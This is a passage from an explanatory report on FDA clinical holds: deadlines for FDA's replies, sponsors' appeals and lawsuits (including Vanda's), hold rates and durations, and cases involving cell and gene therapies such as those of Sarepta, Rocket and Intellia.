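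### How often FDA answers on time

FDA's user-fee agreements with industry set a target for the share of these replies sent on time. The target was 75 percent in fiscal year 1998 and rose to 90 percent the next year, where it remains.

FDA answered 263 of 288 complete responses on time in fiscal year 2024, or 91 percent. It received 239 in fiscal year 2025. By September 30, 2025, it had answered 197 of these on time, 25 were late, and 17 were not yet due. That was 89 percent of those already due, just short of the 90 percent target. If FDA met all 17 remaining deadlines, it would finish at 89.5 percent, which it rounds to 90.

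The percentage of on-time replies fell slightly because FDA received fewer responses, while the number of late replies was 25 in both years at the time of the report. FDA instead blamed the shortfall on the loss of review staff, which is plausible, since a government hiring pause had left it with 17 of the 44 employees it had promised to hire that year with user fees.

The figures also probably show little about university researchers, because FDA said in 2000 that it would measure the target only on commercial INDs. They presumably omit responses that FDA judged incomplete, because the clock never started on those. One hold can produce several responses, and FDA does not report how many of its answers lifted the hold. The 90 percent target is looser than the statute, which makes no allowance for missed deadlines.

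The current user-fee agreement expires in September 2027. In August 2026, FDA published its proposed commitments for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). Congress must pass new legislation for the fees to continue. Industry accepted FDA's revisions to the section on clinical holds, according to FDA minutes of the negotiations. If the agreement lapsed, the 90 percent target would end, but the statutory deadline would remain.

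### The sponsor's choices

The most direct way to end a hold is to supply the missing evidence. In October 2026, the FDA lifted a hold on Aardvark Therapeutics' ARD-101, a drug for Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes constant hunger. *Aardvark Therapeutics wins FDA lift of ARD-101 clinical hold* (2026), a Biotech Times article based on the company's announcement, reported that heart safety studies had found no events at the doses meant for treatment.

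Changing the trial is often quicker than running a new study. The sponsor of the invented drug could amend its protocol in an afternoon to shorten the trial to 14 days, whereas a new 28-day animal study would take 28 days of dosing, plus time to examine the animals and write up the results. If FDA objected to the starting dose because dogs were more sensitive than rats, the sponsor could begin at 32 mg instead of 49 mg. But if patients will eventually need the drug for longer or at higher doses, the sponsor will still have to run the study later.

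A hold applies to work under the American IND, so a sponsor may also be able to run the trial in another country. It can also drop the drug, and a small company may have to, even if the drug is safe, if it would run out of money before finishing the study FDA wants.

### DYNE-251, December 2021 to July 2022

Dyne Therapeutics, a Massachusetts company, developed DYNE-251 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys muscle. The drug makes cells skip a section of a faulty gene, and an antibody fragment helps carry it into muscle. The hold went as follows:

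- **December 2021:** Dyne filed its IND.
- **January 14, 2022:** Dyne received a hold letter asking for additional clinical and nonclinical information. Dyne Therapeutics (2022) announced the hold four days later.
- **Second quarter of 2022:** Dyne planned to reply in this period with data from "existing and ongoing studies", according to Bryson, in *FDA Places Hold on DYNE-251 Clinical Trial Launch in DMD*.
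- **July 5, 2022:** Dyne announced that FDA had lifted the hold and cleared the IND. The patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Dyne Therapeutics Announces FDA Clearance of IND Application for DYNE-251* (2022) passed on the news two days later.

FDA sent its letter within 44 days of Dyne's filing, though the rules allowed it up to 60.

The hold lasted 172 days from the letter to the announcement. If FDA met its thirty-day deadline and Dyne announced the decision promptly, Dyne spent at least 142 days preparing its successful response, which arrived in early June or later. The thirty-day limit on FDA's reply, which gets most of the attention, applied to less than a fifth of the hold.

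Dyne did not seem to need an entirely new study, since it expected to rely on work already done or under way. This suggests that the FDA wanted results that Dyne didn't yet have when it filed.

It is hard to say how much the hold delayed the trial. Fierce Biotech's *Dyne another day* reported that Dyne could still start in mid-2022 as planned. But if the IND had taken effect in January, Dyne could have started months earlier, provided it was ready.

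### Disputing a hold inside FDA

A sponsor that thinks FDA is wrong can ask it to reconsider under section 312.48 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which treats procedural and scientific disagreements differently. For a procedural problem, such as a late reply or a meeting FDA won't schedule, the sponsor goes first to the review division and then to an ombudsman, who investigates and tries to arrange a fair solution.

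A sponsor that disagrees with FDA on the science first talks to the reviewers and can then request a meeting with them and their managers. It may bring its own consultants and suggest that FDA invite outside experts, but FDA decides whether to invite them. FDA may refer a major scientific question to one of its standing advisory committees. The sponsor has no right to a decision by anyone outside the agency, and the hold stays in force throughout.

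Formal disputes are uncommon. FDA counted 35 responses to major disputes in 2020, 16 in fiscal year 2024 (15 of them on time) and 7 in fiscal year 2025. These counts include disputes about marketing applications as well as holds, and FDA sometimes sends several responses to one appeal. Even if all 16 responses in fiscal year 2024 concerned holds, ordinary responses to holds outnumbered them 18 to 1 that year.

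This doesn't show that sponsors usually agree with FDA. A company may think another study FDA demands is unnecessary but find it quicker to run the study than to argue. It may also be reluctant to antagonise the agency that will later decide whether it can sell the drug.

### Vanda's lawsuits

Sponsors rarely take a hold to court. Vanda Pharmaceuticals is an exception, having sued repeatedly over its drug tradipitant.

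In April 2018 Vanda proposed a 52-week extension of a trial of a drug for gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. That December the FDA imposed a partial hold, requiring longer animal toxicity studies before people took the drug for more than 12 weeks (Fierce Biotech, *FDA wins legal dispute with Vanda over partial clinical hold*). Vanda sued in early 2019, arguing that the requirement had no good scientific basis.

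The court first sent the decision back to FDA, at the agency's request, for a fuller explanation. FDA asked for the hold to stay in place in the meantime. FDA Law Blog's *A Doggone Shame for Vanda* questioned whether FDA would re-examine the science or merely write a better explanation. *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit* (Mezher, 2020) reports that Judge John Bates ruled for FDA on January 31, 2020. Vanda was still on partial hold after about a year in court.

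Vanda had more success within FDA with a different hold, which limited participants in a motion sickness study to 90 doses. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported that Vanda dropped a lawsuit over that hold in October 2025 as part of a wider agreement with FDA that also paused other disputes. Vanda filed a formal dispute, and CDER's leadership reviewed the hold again. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* reports that by early December FDA had agreed that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction, not a chronic condition, so Vanda did not need a six-month dog study.

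Vanda's case is weak evidence that an internal appeal works better than a lawsuit, because FDA had agreed to an expedited review as part of a truce with the company, which kept suing it. Other sponsors may not get the same attention.

Despite the truce, Vanda sued on April 27, 2026 over another partial hold, which prevents it from studying the drug's long-term safety in gastroparesis patients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026). By then tradipitant had a brand name, Nereus, but Vanda still could not run the kind of long study it had proposed eight years earlier.

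### Inactive status

If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, FDA may place the IND on inactive status under section 312.45. The sponsor can request this, or FDA can propose it and give the sponsor thirty days to object. A partial hold does not count, because some of the work can continue.

The sponsor of an inactive IND must notify its investigators and have stocks of the drug returned or otherwise disposed of, but it no longer has to file annual reports. Inactive status may suit a company that wants to be able to resume development later without spending money on the drug in the meantime.

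To resume, the sponsor files a new plan and protocol. Section 312.45 lets trials restart thirty days after FDA receives the filing unless FDA orders a hold. This appears to restore the original rule that a trial may start if FDA does not object. But section 312.42 still forbids a sponsor to resume a trial on hold until FDA gives notice. A sponsor would be unwise to treat a year of inactivity as a way to end a hold, and FDA could order another one.

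### Termination

FDA may terminate an IND that has been inactive for five years. Under section 312.44 it can also propose termination on many of the grounds that justify a hold, and for misconduct such as false statements, failure to report serious reactions or promotion of an unapproved drug. In phases 2 and 3 it can also propose termination if there is convincing evidence that the drug does not work. If the IND is terminated, the sponsor must end every trial under it and recall or dispose of the unused drug.

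FDA generally tries informal discussion or a hold before proposing to terminate an IND. If it proposes termination, the sponsor has thirty days to reply, and FDA terminates the IND if the sponsor misses the deadline. If FDA rejects the reply, the sponsor has ten days to request a formal hearing within the agency. FDA can skip these steps only when a trial presents an immediate and substantial danger to health. In that case, the director of CDER or CBER terminates the IND at once, and the sponsor can have a hearing afterwards on whether to reinstate it.

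A sponsor facing termination has a stronger right to be heard than one facing a hold, even though a hold that FDA never lifts stops the trial just as completely. FDA can usually leave a hold in place until the sponsor resolves the agency's concerns or gives up.

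## How often holds are imposed and how long they last

People measure how often FDA imposes clinical holds in three ways: the share of new INDs held within the first thirty days, the number of hold orders issued in a year, and the share of drugs held at some point in their development. These figures can differ by a factor of eight or more without contradicting each other, so a hold "rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which one it refers to.

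### New applications held within thirty days

The best figures for new INDs are from fiscal year 2013 (October 2012 to September 2013). They cover every IND first submitted to CDER that year and come from CDER's internal database and hold letters rather than company announcements. Of the 1,410 INDs mentioned earlier, CDER placed 125, or 8.9 percent, on hold within thirty days of filing. The count excludes CBER's products and any hold on a trial that had already begun.

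Companies and academic researchers had about the same hold rate. CDER held 60 commercial INDs and 65 research INDs, and each group filed roughly half of the total, so both rates were close to 9 percent. The published figures of 4.3 and 4.6 percent are lower because they are shares of all 1,410 INDs. CDER held INDs for rare diseases slightly more often than those for common ones, at 25 of 211 (11.8 percent) against 100 of 1,199 (8.3 percent).

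Of the 125 INDs on hold, 77 were for drugs with a new active ingredient and 48 were for drugs that FDA had already approved in another form or for another use. These figures don't show whether new drugs have a higher hold rate, because nobody sorted the other 1,285 INDs the same way. A higher rate would make sense, since reviewers know less about new drugs.

A year after CDER imposed the holds, 64 of the 125 INDs had become active. The other 61 were still on hold or their sponsors had withdrawn them. INDs for rare diseases became active more often (19 of 25) than those for common diseases (45 of 100). Counting the INDs that CDER never held, more than 95 percent of the year's filings were active within a year.

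That last figure is probably a little too high, because it seems to count every IND that avoided a hold as active, although some sponsors had presumably withdrawn theirs before day thirty. Withdrawals also affect the 8.9 percent. If another 70 sponsors, about 5 percent of the total, had withdrawn because a hold was coming, FDA would in effect have stopped nearly 14 percent of new INDs. The number of such withdrawals is not public.

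A 2020 FDA analysis found a seemingly similar rate for cancer drugs. FDA had placed holds on 75 of 956 products, or 7.8 percent, whose sponsors filed INDs from 2014 to 2017. According to Awesome Capital's *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), which reposts an article from the medical news site Medscape, FDA imposed two thirds of these holds before a phase 1 trial began. That would be about 50 products, or 5 percent. The other third may include holds on INDs that opened with a later-phase trial as well as holds on running trials, so FDA probably held between 5 and 8 percent of cancer drugs during the thirty-day wait.

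FDA most often placed holds on first-in-human cancer trials and trials from sponsors with little experience. Sponsors of unusual products may also face holds more often. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that FDA initially allowed only 69 percent of plant-based INDs for cancer and 58 percent of other plant-based INDs to proceed.

### The yearly number of hold orders

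The most widely quoted yearly totals come from the Wall Street Journal, which obtained some of its data through a Freedom of Information Act request. In January 2023 it reported that the FDA had halted trials an average of 664 times a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 a year in the previous five years. The FDA had imposed 747 holds in 2022 by mid-December. The article's opening, reproduced by the nonprofit Center for Genetics and Society, links the increase to the industry's move into cell and gene therapies.

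Some of the increase reflects more research. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA takes wary approach on trials with cutting-edge drugs* (2023) notes that analysts made this point to the Journal. By the Journal's figures, holds rose by 66 percent and trial applications by 43 percent between 2014 and 2021, so the number of holds per application rose by roughly 16 percent.

Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) gives separate totals for CDER and CBER. CDER imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, its highest total in twelve years, compared with 234 in 2018 and a low of 198 in 2012. The 2022 total consisted of 259 full holds and 121 partial holds, a distinction few published counts make. CBER imposed 115 holds in calendar year 2022, 70 on cell and gene therapies and 45 on its other products.

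These totals cast doubt on the Journal's explanation. CBER's holds on cell and gene therapies fell by more than half after reaching 147 in 2018, while CDER's holds on other drugs rose by 62 percent. Endpoints News' *Hold the phone, biopharma* (2022) describes a note by Michael Yee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, who saw a sharp rise in holds over the previous 18 to 24 months after a decade of little change. Yee may well have been right about the total, but if Pink Sheet's figures are correct, most of the rise came from CDER, which does not review cell and gene therapies.

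### Why the 2022 totals disagree

Pink Sheet's figures for 2022 add up to 495 holds, 252 fewer than the Journal's 747. None of the published accounts explains the difference.

The two counts cover slightly different periods, because CDER's fiscal year ran from October 2021 to September 2022 and the Journal counted by calendar year. This difference can explain little of the gap. For the dates alone to produce it, CDER would have had to impose about 250 more holds in the last three months of 2022 than in the last three months of 2021, but it averaged only 95 per quarter.

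The Journal may have counted something different, such as each trial that a hold affected, or each letter that kept an existing hold in place. Such letters seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because FDA received 344 complete responses to holds in fiscal year 2022 and would have had to reject nearly three quarters of them to send 252 extra letters. FDA's count probably omits responses from research sponsors, though, which would add some. The Journal may also have included kinds of filing that Pink Sheet's sources left out, such as requests for expanded access.

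The gap also seems to have existed before 2022. In 2018 CDER imposed 234 holds and CBER imposed 147 on cell and gene therapies. CBER's holds on other products peaked at 95 in 2020, so the total for 2018 was at most 476, far below the Journal's average of 664 for that period. A gap that lasts for years is more likely to come from a difference in definitions than from an error in one year's data. Each series may still show its own trend fairly well, but comparing one year's figure from the Journal with the next year's from Pink Sheet would be a mistake.

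### What to divide by

Turning a yearly total of holds into a rate requires a count of INDs, and the available counts differ widely. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* lists 1,865 new INDs received by CDER in 2022, 1,124 of them commercial and 741 research. This count leaves out expanded access INDs, biosimilars (near-copies of approved biological products) and INDs that FDA had not yet classified. FDA's *Office of New Drugs 2022 Annual Report* (2023) shows that the office managed safety reviews for over 2,950 new INDs that year. The excluded categories probably account for most of the difference.

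CDER's 380 holds equal 20 percent of 1,865 and 13 percent of 2,950. Many of those holds stopped trials that were already running, so neither percentage is the share of new INDs on hold.

Holds can also be compared with the number of INDs that CDER has open. FDA publishes a yearly count of INDs with activity, which FDA's *INDs with Activity* defines as the new INDs received in a year plus the older ones for which FDA received any document that year. The count was 13,810 in 2021, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity*, and 14,622 in FDA's table for 2023. Using the midpoint, about 14,200, as an estimate for 2022 gives a rate of 2.7 holds per hundred INDs.

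This rate understates the risk to an active programme. An IND counts as having activity even if its sponsor sent in only an annual report, and FDA has little reason to hold an IND under which nobody is taking the drug. But one IND can receive two holds in a year, which pushes the rate up slightly.

The 2013 and 2022 figures together give a rough idea of whether the 8.9 percent rate is out of date. CDER's lowest yearly total was 198 holds, so the 125 holds on new INDs in fiscal year 2013 were at most 63 percent of that year's total. If the proportion was the same in 2022, CDER held at most 240 new INDs, or 13 percent of those it received. If the rate was still 8.9 percent, about 166 of the 380 holds were on new INDs and 214 on later work. Both estimates are guesses, but they show that the record total in 2022 is compatible with no change in how FDA treats new INDs.

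### Drugs held at some point in development

FDA can impose a hold at any time during a drug's trials, which can last many years, so a drug is more likely to be held at some point than in its first thirty days. Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, looked at FDA's 112 cancer approvals in 2020 and 2021. Small biotechnology companies had developed the drugs in 40 of them. According to the companies' disclosures, FDA had placed 9 of the 40 on a full or partial hold at some point.

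That is 22.5 percent, but with only 40 drugs the true rate for similar drugs could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38 percent. The rate for all drugs may be higher, because the sample includes only drugs that FDA eventually approved and so leaves out any whose sponsor gave up during a hold. Any holds that companies never announced would also raise the rate.

The yearly rate can be reconciled with this one. A drug with a 2.7 percent chance of a hold each year would have about a 20 percent chance of at least one hold over eight years of trials. The calculation is crude, since the risk is not the same every year, but it shows how FDA could hold fewer than 3 percent of INDs each year and still hold one in five successful drugs at some point.

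| What the figure measures | Period | Held | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New INDs at CDER held within thirty days | Fiscal 2013 | 125 | 1,410 | 8.9% |
| Cancer products held, at any stage the analysis covered | INDs filed 2014–2017 | 75 | 956 | 7.8% |
| CDER hold orders against INDs with activity | Fiscal 2022 | 380 | About 14,200 | 2.7% |
| Approved cancer drugs from small companies ever held | Approved 2020–2021 | 9 | 40 | 22.5% |

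### How long holds last

For the 64 INDs from fiscal year 2013 that came off hold within a year, the median hold lasted 111 days, with a range of 32 to 341. This is the best available figure for new INDs, but it leaves out the holds that did not end within a year. The median for all 125 INDs is the length of the 63rd shortest hold, which was the second longest of the 64. Unless the lengths were unusually clustered, that hold lasted much closer to 341 days than to 111. A sponsor that has just received a hold should probably expect it to last most of a year, if FDA lifts it at all.

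Snyder and colleagues searched American companies' press releases and investor calls for the words "clinical hold" and found 39 holds on cancer drugs from 2016 to 2021. Among holds that were resolved, the median duration was 74 days for toxicity and 108 days for manufacturing problems. By the time of the study, FDA had lifted 27 of the 39 holds, 6 had ended with the programme's termination and 6 were still in force. FDA had lifted all 7 manufacturing holds but only 18 of the 29 toxicity holds.

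The hold resolved most quickly in that study was on a trial of JCAR015, a CAR-T therapy from Juno. FDA imposed it in July 2016 after three of the first 20 patients died. Juno blamed fludarabine, a drug given beforehand to prepare patients' bodies for the therapy, and FDA lifted the hold after five days. Two more patients then died, and FDA imposed a second hold that November, which it never lifted. Juno moved on to a redesigned therapy, JCAR017, which FDA eventually approved. A short hold is therefore not evidence that anyone has found the real cause of the problem.

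Studies of cell and gene therapies report longer holds. Researchers identified 33 holds that companies had announced between January 2020 and December 2022, which lasted an average of 6.2 months, with some lasting more than 19 months. FDA had lifted 80 percent of them by the end of the study. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) describes a University of Southern California poster by Harish Venkatesh and Eunkoo Pacifici, who collected 94 holds on all kinds of drugs from January 2020 to January 2024 and also gave an average of 6.2 months. The identical averages are slightly suspicious because the samples differ, and the second figure may repeat the first.

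An average of 6.2 months can be consistent with a median of 74 or 108 days, because a few very long holds raise an average a good deal but barely affect a median. Individual holds also vary widely in length. The FDA placed a hold on Iovance's cell therapy for lung cancer in December 2023 after a death and lifted it the following March, once the company had added safety monitoring. A partial hold on bluebird bio's sickle cell gene therapy lasted a year.

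The figures from announced holds also rest on a small and unusual sample. The poster's 94 holds cover four years, whereas the two centres imposed 495 in 2022 alone by Pink Sheet's count. It is usually companies listed on a stock exchange that announce holds, so these studies provide very little evidence about universities or private companies. Large companies may not announce a hold that is minor for them. Snyder and colleagues could find only companies that still existed, so they missed any that went bankrupt during a hold, whose holds would have been among the longest.

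### Since 2022

FDA does not routinely publish how many holds it imposes, so recent evidence is thin. According to Pink Sheet, CBER had imposed 65 holds in 2023 by about August, 40 of them on cell and gene therapies. At that pace it would have imposed around 100 by the end of the year, somewhat fewer than in 2022.

After that, the best official series is the number of complete responses to holds in FDA's performance reports to Congress. FDA received 261 in fiscal year 2020, 275 in 2021, 344 in 2022, 282 in 2023, 288 in 2024 and 239 in 2025. The 2022 peak came in the same year as CDER's record number of holds, which suggests that the series follows the number of holds to some extent.

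The 2025 figure is 18 percent below the average of the previous five years. Research activity did not fall, since CDER's INDs with activity rose from 14,870 in 2024 to 15,124 in 2025. FDA may have imposed fewer holds, but the figure would also drop if more sponsors abandoned their drugs, because those sponsors send no response. Responses also arrive months after the holds they answer, so some of those in 2025 may concern holds imposed in 2024.

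### What a rate of one in eleven can mean

It is tempting to conclude from the 8.9 percent that FDA's review catches the few bad applications and lets the rest through. The rate alone cannot show this. Imagine two agencies that each receive 1,000 INDs and hold 89:

- At the first agency, 100 of the INDs have a serious problem. Reviewers catch 80 of them and wrongly hold 9 sound ones, and 20 unsafe trials go ahead.
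- At the second agency, 300 of the INDs have a serious problem. Reviewers catch only 75 and wrongly hold 14 sound ones, and 225 unsafe trials go ahead.

The hold rate is 8.9 percent at both agencies. To tell them apart, one would need to know how many of the INDs they cleared should have been stopped.

There are at least five explanations for a rate this low, and they can all be partly true.

**Sponsors file good applications.** Companies do not want to injure volunteers, and they can follow published guidance. Half of the held INDs became active within a year, often after the sponsor supplied missing information or added safeguards, which supports this explanation. The best test would be to give a sample of cleared INDs to a second team of reviewers who did not know the original decision. If they found few serious problems, the applications were good.

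FDA's pre-IND advice may resolve problems that would otherwise lead to a hold. FDA could make the comparison of similar sponsors suggested earlier by linking its meeting records to IND outcomes.

The threat of a hold deters sponsors, which could be good if it discourages dangerous trials, or bad if it discourages useful ones or makes sponsors run unnecessary studies. The hold rate would be low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. It would help to know how many sponsors attend a pre-IND meeting and then never file, and why, and how much more data the typical IND contains than the guidance calls for.

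Review may be lenient, since reviewers have only thirty days and may miss problems. One could test this by counting how often FDA held a trial in its first year because of a problem already visible in the original file, and how often participants in cleared trials suffered serious harm that the animal data had predicted. The 2013 figures can't provide these counts because they follow only the 125 INDs that CDER held, not the 1,285 it let through.

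Some holds may only give reviewers more time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained to Pink Sheet that FDA's questions "always hit at the end of the ninth inning", and mentioned a suspicion that the agency uses such questions to get around the short deadline. Peter Marks, then director of CBER, acknowledged that workload contributed to the number of holds at that centre, along with inexperienced sponsors and incomplete files. If holds became more common when reviewers had more INDs, the rate would partly reflect staffing and would overstate safety concerns.

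Good applications and early advice seem likely to explain much of the low rate of holds, because sponsors have strong reasons to prepare carefully and most held INDs had problems that a sponsor could fix. It is less certain that review is strict enough. Most phase 1 trials are small and closely monitored, so a flawed trial that goes ahead usually harms nobody, and weak review could go unnoticed for years.

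In at least half of the cell and gene therapy cases where FDA lifted the hold, it had required a change to the trial protocol. This is some evidence that holds do more than delay trials, though it does not prove that the original protocols would have hurt anyone.

FDA already has most of the data these tests need, including meeting minutes, hold letters, safety reports and the files of the INDs it cleared. It could publish the results as totals without naming companies or drugs, as it did for the 125 holds of fiscal year 2013.

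## Disputes over holds on cell and gene therapies

FDA is more likely to put a new cell or gene therapy on hold than an ordinary drug. It received 585 INDs for these therapies from 2021 to 2023 and put 126 of them, or 21.5 percent, on hold within thirty days, according to FDA figures quoted in Outsourced Pharma (2024). CDER's rate in fiscal year 2013 was 8.9 percent. The comparison is rough because the years are far apart, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

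A gene therapy adds, replaces or edits genes in a patient's cells. A cell therapy consists of living cells, often the patient's own, as in the CAR-T treatments described earlier. Many companies and some members of Congress think CBER has been too quick to stop trials. Others think most of the holds result from the nature of the products.

### Why these products strain the hold system

A hold on a pill normally stops everyone in the trial from taking the drug. Gene therapy patients usually get a single dose that can't be removed, so a hold can protect patients who haven't been treated yet, but for the rest, doctors can only watch for harm and treat it.

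The single dose also weakens the usual precaution of starting low. Many gene therapies are delivered by an adeno-associated virus (AAV), a harmless virus whose own genes manufacturers replace with the therapeutic one. The patient's immune system learns to recognise the virus, so a second dose would probably fail or cause a dangerous reaction. A patient whose first dose is too low may therefore lose their only chance of treatment.

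Some harms take years to appear. In slides on first-in-human cancer trials, FDA's Jaigirdar (2021) listed new tumours and "insertional mutagenesis" among the risks. Insertional mutagenesis occurs when DNA from the therapy lands in a patient's chromosome and disrupts nearby genes. If it switches on a gene that drives growth, the cell may multiply into a cancer.

FDA put Skysona, bluebird bio's treatment for a fatal childhood brain disease, on hold in 2021 after one patient developed a bone marrow disorder that can lead to leukaemia, and approved it in 2022. By late 2024, seven of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancer, between 14 and 92 months after treatment. FDA recommends following patients for up to fifteen years after therapies designed to insert DNA into chromosomes, and for up to five years after AAV therapies, whose DNA mostly stays outside them.

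Animal studies are also a weaker guide for these therapies than for conventional drugs. Many people have already caught natural AAV, so their immune systems may attack a therapy delivered by AAV in ways that a laboratory mouse's would not. Researchers usually test human CAR-T cells in mice without working immune systems, because normal mice would reject the cells. These mice are unlikely to show the immune reactions that make CAR-T dangerous in people. The starting-dose calculation described earlier does not suit CAR-T either, because the cells multiply inside the patient.

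Finally, the product varies. Each CAR-T dose is its own batch, made from one patient's cells. An AAV batch contains some virus shells without the gene inside, and their share can change when the sponsor alters or scales up its process. The sponsor then has to show that the new material is comparable to what it tested before. Even a small impurity can lead to a hold. In 2018 FDA put the gene therapy now called Elevidys on hold for two months after a stray DNA fragment turned up in material used to make it.

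### The 2023 letter from Congress

On March 26, 2023, U.S. Representatives Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee, wrote to Peter Marks, then director of CBER. They accepted that holds are an important tool, but said researchers and patients had told them that CBER was ordering holds over issues it could have resolved by talking to the sponsor. They reminded Marks of the rule that reviewers must normally attempt such a discussion before ordering a hold, and wrote that CBER should not use holds to gain time to review a protocol.

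Guthrie and Eshoo also objected that CBER increasingly answered meeting requests only in writing. A sponsor that misreads a written answer may not find out until FDA orders a hold.

The legal part of this complaint is fairly weak. The rule requires only an attempt, in no particular form, so a call on day 28 could satisfy it. The practical part is stronger and had been raised before. Pink Sheet reported that the gene therapy company REGENXBIO sued FDA in November 2019 over holds on an eye treatment, claiming that the agency had given neither advance warning nor a reasoned explanation. FDA removed the hold in January 2020, though not necessarily because of the lawsuit.

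Some of the statistics in the letter were wrong or at least misleading. Guthrie and Eshoo wrote that CBER generated 90 percent of all FDA's holds and that 40 percent concerned cell and gene therapies. According to counts Pink Sheet obtained later that year, CBER imposed less than a quarter of FDA's holds in 2022, and cell and gene therapies accounted for about 14 percent. Consultants were still quoting the 40 percent figure a year later, for example in *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies* (Kweder and Hilscher, 2024).

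The complaint depends on how many holds a conversation could have prevented, not on those figures. Guthrie and Eshoo asked for the right data. They wanted to know how many holds were placed on new INDs, how often reviewers contacted sponsors during the thirty days and, if CBER did not track this, whether it should. The 126 early holds are part of the answer. They average about 42 a year, compared with 70 holds of all kinds on these products in 2022. If 2022 was typical, most holds stopped trials in which nobody had yet received the product.

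### CBER's reply and its staffing

In February 2023, a month before the letter, Marks conceded part of the complaint. He told a conference that reviewers could probably have worked with some competent sponsors to resolve their problems, but "we just haven't had the bandwidth", according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Cell/Gene Therapy Office ‘Aggressively Recruiting’ Amid Reorg, Senior Staff Departures* (2023). He said the thirty days were sometimes nearly over by the time reviewers worked out what was going on in a file.

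A reviewer who runs out of time and orders a hold has used the hold to get more time, whatever the motive. This is close to what Guthrie and Eshoo alleged.

The office was stretched. It had 666 INDs in 2020, up from fewer than 400 in 2014. Its long-time director was retiring, and several senior colleagues, some with decades of experience, had recently left. User fees paid for 125 new posts, but Marks expected that staffing the office properly would take a year or two, partly because industry pays better.

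Reviewers' inexperience may have mattered as much as their numbers. Julie Jadlowsky of the University of Pennsylvania, who files INDs for many small, similar trials, described getting "a lot of divergent feedback" from reviewers, which she said could mean a hold over an issue that had never been a problem before (Pink Sheet's *US FDA Open To Cell Therapy ‘Assessment Aid’*). It is much harder for sponsors to prepare for a requirement that varies by reviewer than for one that is merely strict.

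In May 2023 Marks said CBER would look for "more mutually agreeable ways" of handling these issues, perhaps borrowing procedures from its other offices. The centre gained a net 32 employees in fiscal year 2023 and ran a pilot programme on holds in 2023 and 2024. Tull, Boehmer and colleagues at the FDA assessed the pilot in *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs* and, according to Inside Health Policy, concluded that it had reduced holds on gene therapies. The team included Nicole Verdun, who had led the gene therapy office, so officials were partly judging their own work. Holds on these products had also been falling since 2018, so some of the reduction might have happened anyway.

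Christopher Joneckis, a CBER official, gave a similar explanation at a 2024 conference, crediting early discussions with sponsors for a fall in the centre's holds (RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024)). Guthrie and Eshoo had a point if more staff and earlier discussions reduce holds, because some of the earlier holds would then have been avoidable.

The best-known holds since then have been different. They followed deaths, serious injuries or tumours in people who had already received the product.

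### Rocket, May to August 2025

In late May 2025, Rocket Pharmaceuticals announced that a patient had died in its phase 2 trial of RP-A501 and that FDA had placed the trial on hold. RP-A501 is an AAV gene therapy for Danon disease, an inherited disorder that destroys the heart muscle. The patient had developed capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid escapes from the blood vessels. Rocket had recently added a new drug to the immune-suppressing treatment patients received before the dose. Chief executive Gaurav Shah said the company was investigating an "unexpected and paradoxical" effect, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*.

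The FDA lifted the hold in August, after just under three months. Rocket agreed to return to an immune-suppressing regimen closer to the one it had used for children in phase 1, according to Indian Pharma Post's *FDA lifts hold on Rocket Pharma's gene therapy trial* (2025), which drew on the company's announcement. It also lowered the dose and planned to treat the next three patients one at a time. Nobody can know whether another patient would have died without the hold, but the trial's treatment plan changed as well as its timetable.

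### Sarepta, July 2025

Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and was testing related gene therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophies, which weaken the muscles around the hips and shoulders. In March and June 2025 the company disclosed that two teenage boys had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. In July it emerged that a 51-year-old man in one of the limb-girdle trials had also died of acute liver failure.

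On July 18 FDA put the limb-girdle trials on hold and asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first, then agreed on July 21 to pause shipments. A week later FDA recommended resuming them for patients who can still walk. Neither of the boys who died could walk. In November FDA limited the approval to patients who can walk and added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver failure.

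BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* calls this a standoff, and the dispute shows a limit of the clinical hold. FDA could stop the experimental products on its own authority, and Sarepta had to obey at once. But Elevidys was already on sale, and suspending a licence is much more drastic than ordering a hold, so FDA began with a request. FDA could therefore act faster on the trials than on the approved product, although two of the three deaths followed treatment with the approved product.

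### Intellia, October 2025 to early 2026

Intellia Therapeutics' nex-z uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off a gene in the liver. It is meant to treat transthyretin amyloidosis, in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart and nerves. In October 2025 a patient developed signs of severe liver injury in the larger of its two phase 3 trials, the one that enrolled people with heart disease. Intellia announced on October 27 that it had paused dosing in both trials, and FDA placed both on hold two days later. The patient died on November 5.

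In January 2026 the FDA lifted the hold on the smaller trial, in patients with nerve damage, after Intellia agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely. The agency kept the heart trial, where the death occurred, on hold longer.

The holds did not cover Intellia's other late-stage CRISPR drug, which also edits liver cells and is meant to treat a rare swelling disorder. Its phase 3 trial had already finished enrolling, so a hold would have protected few people. The trial later succeeded.

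### REGENXBIO, January and August 2026

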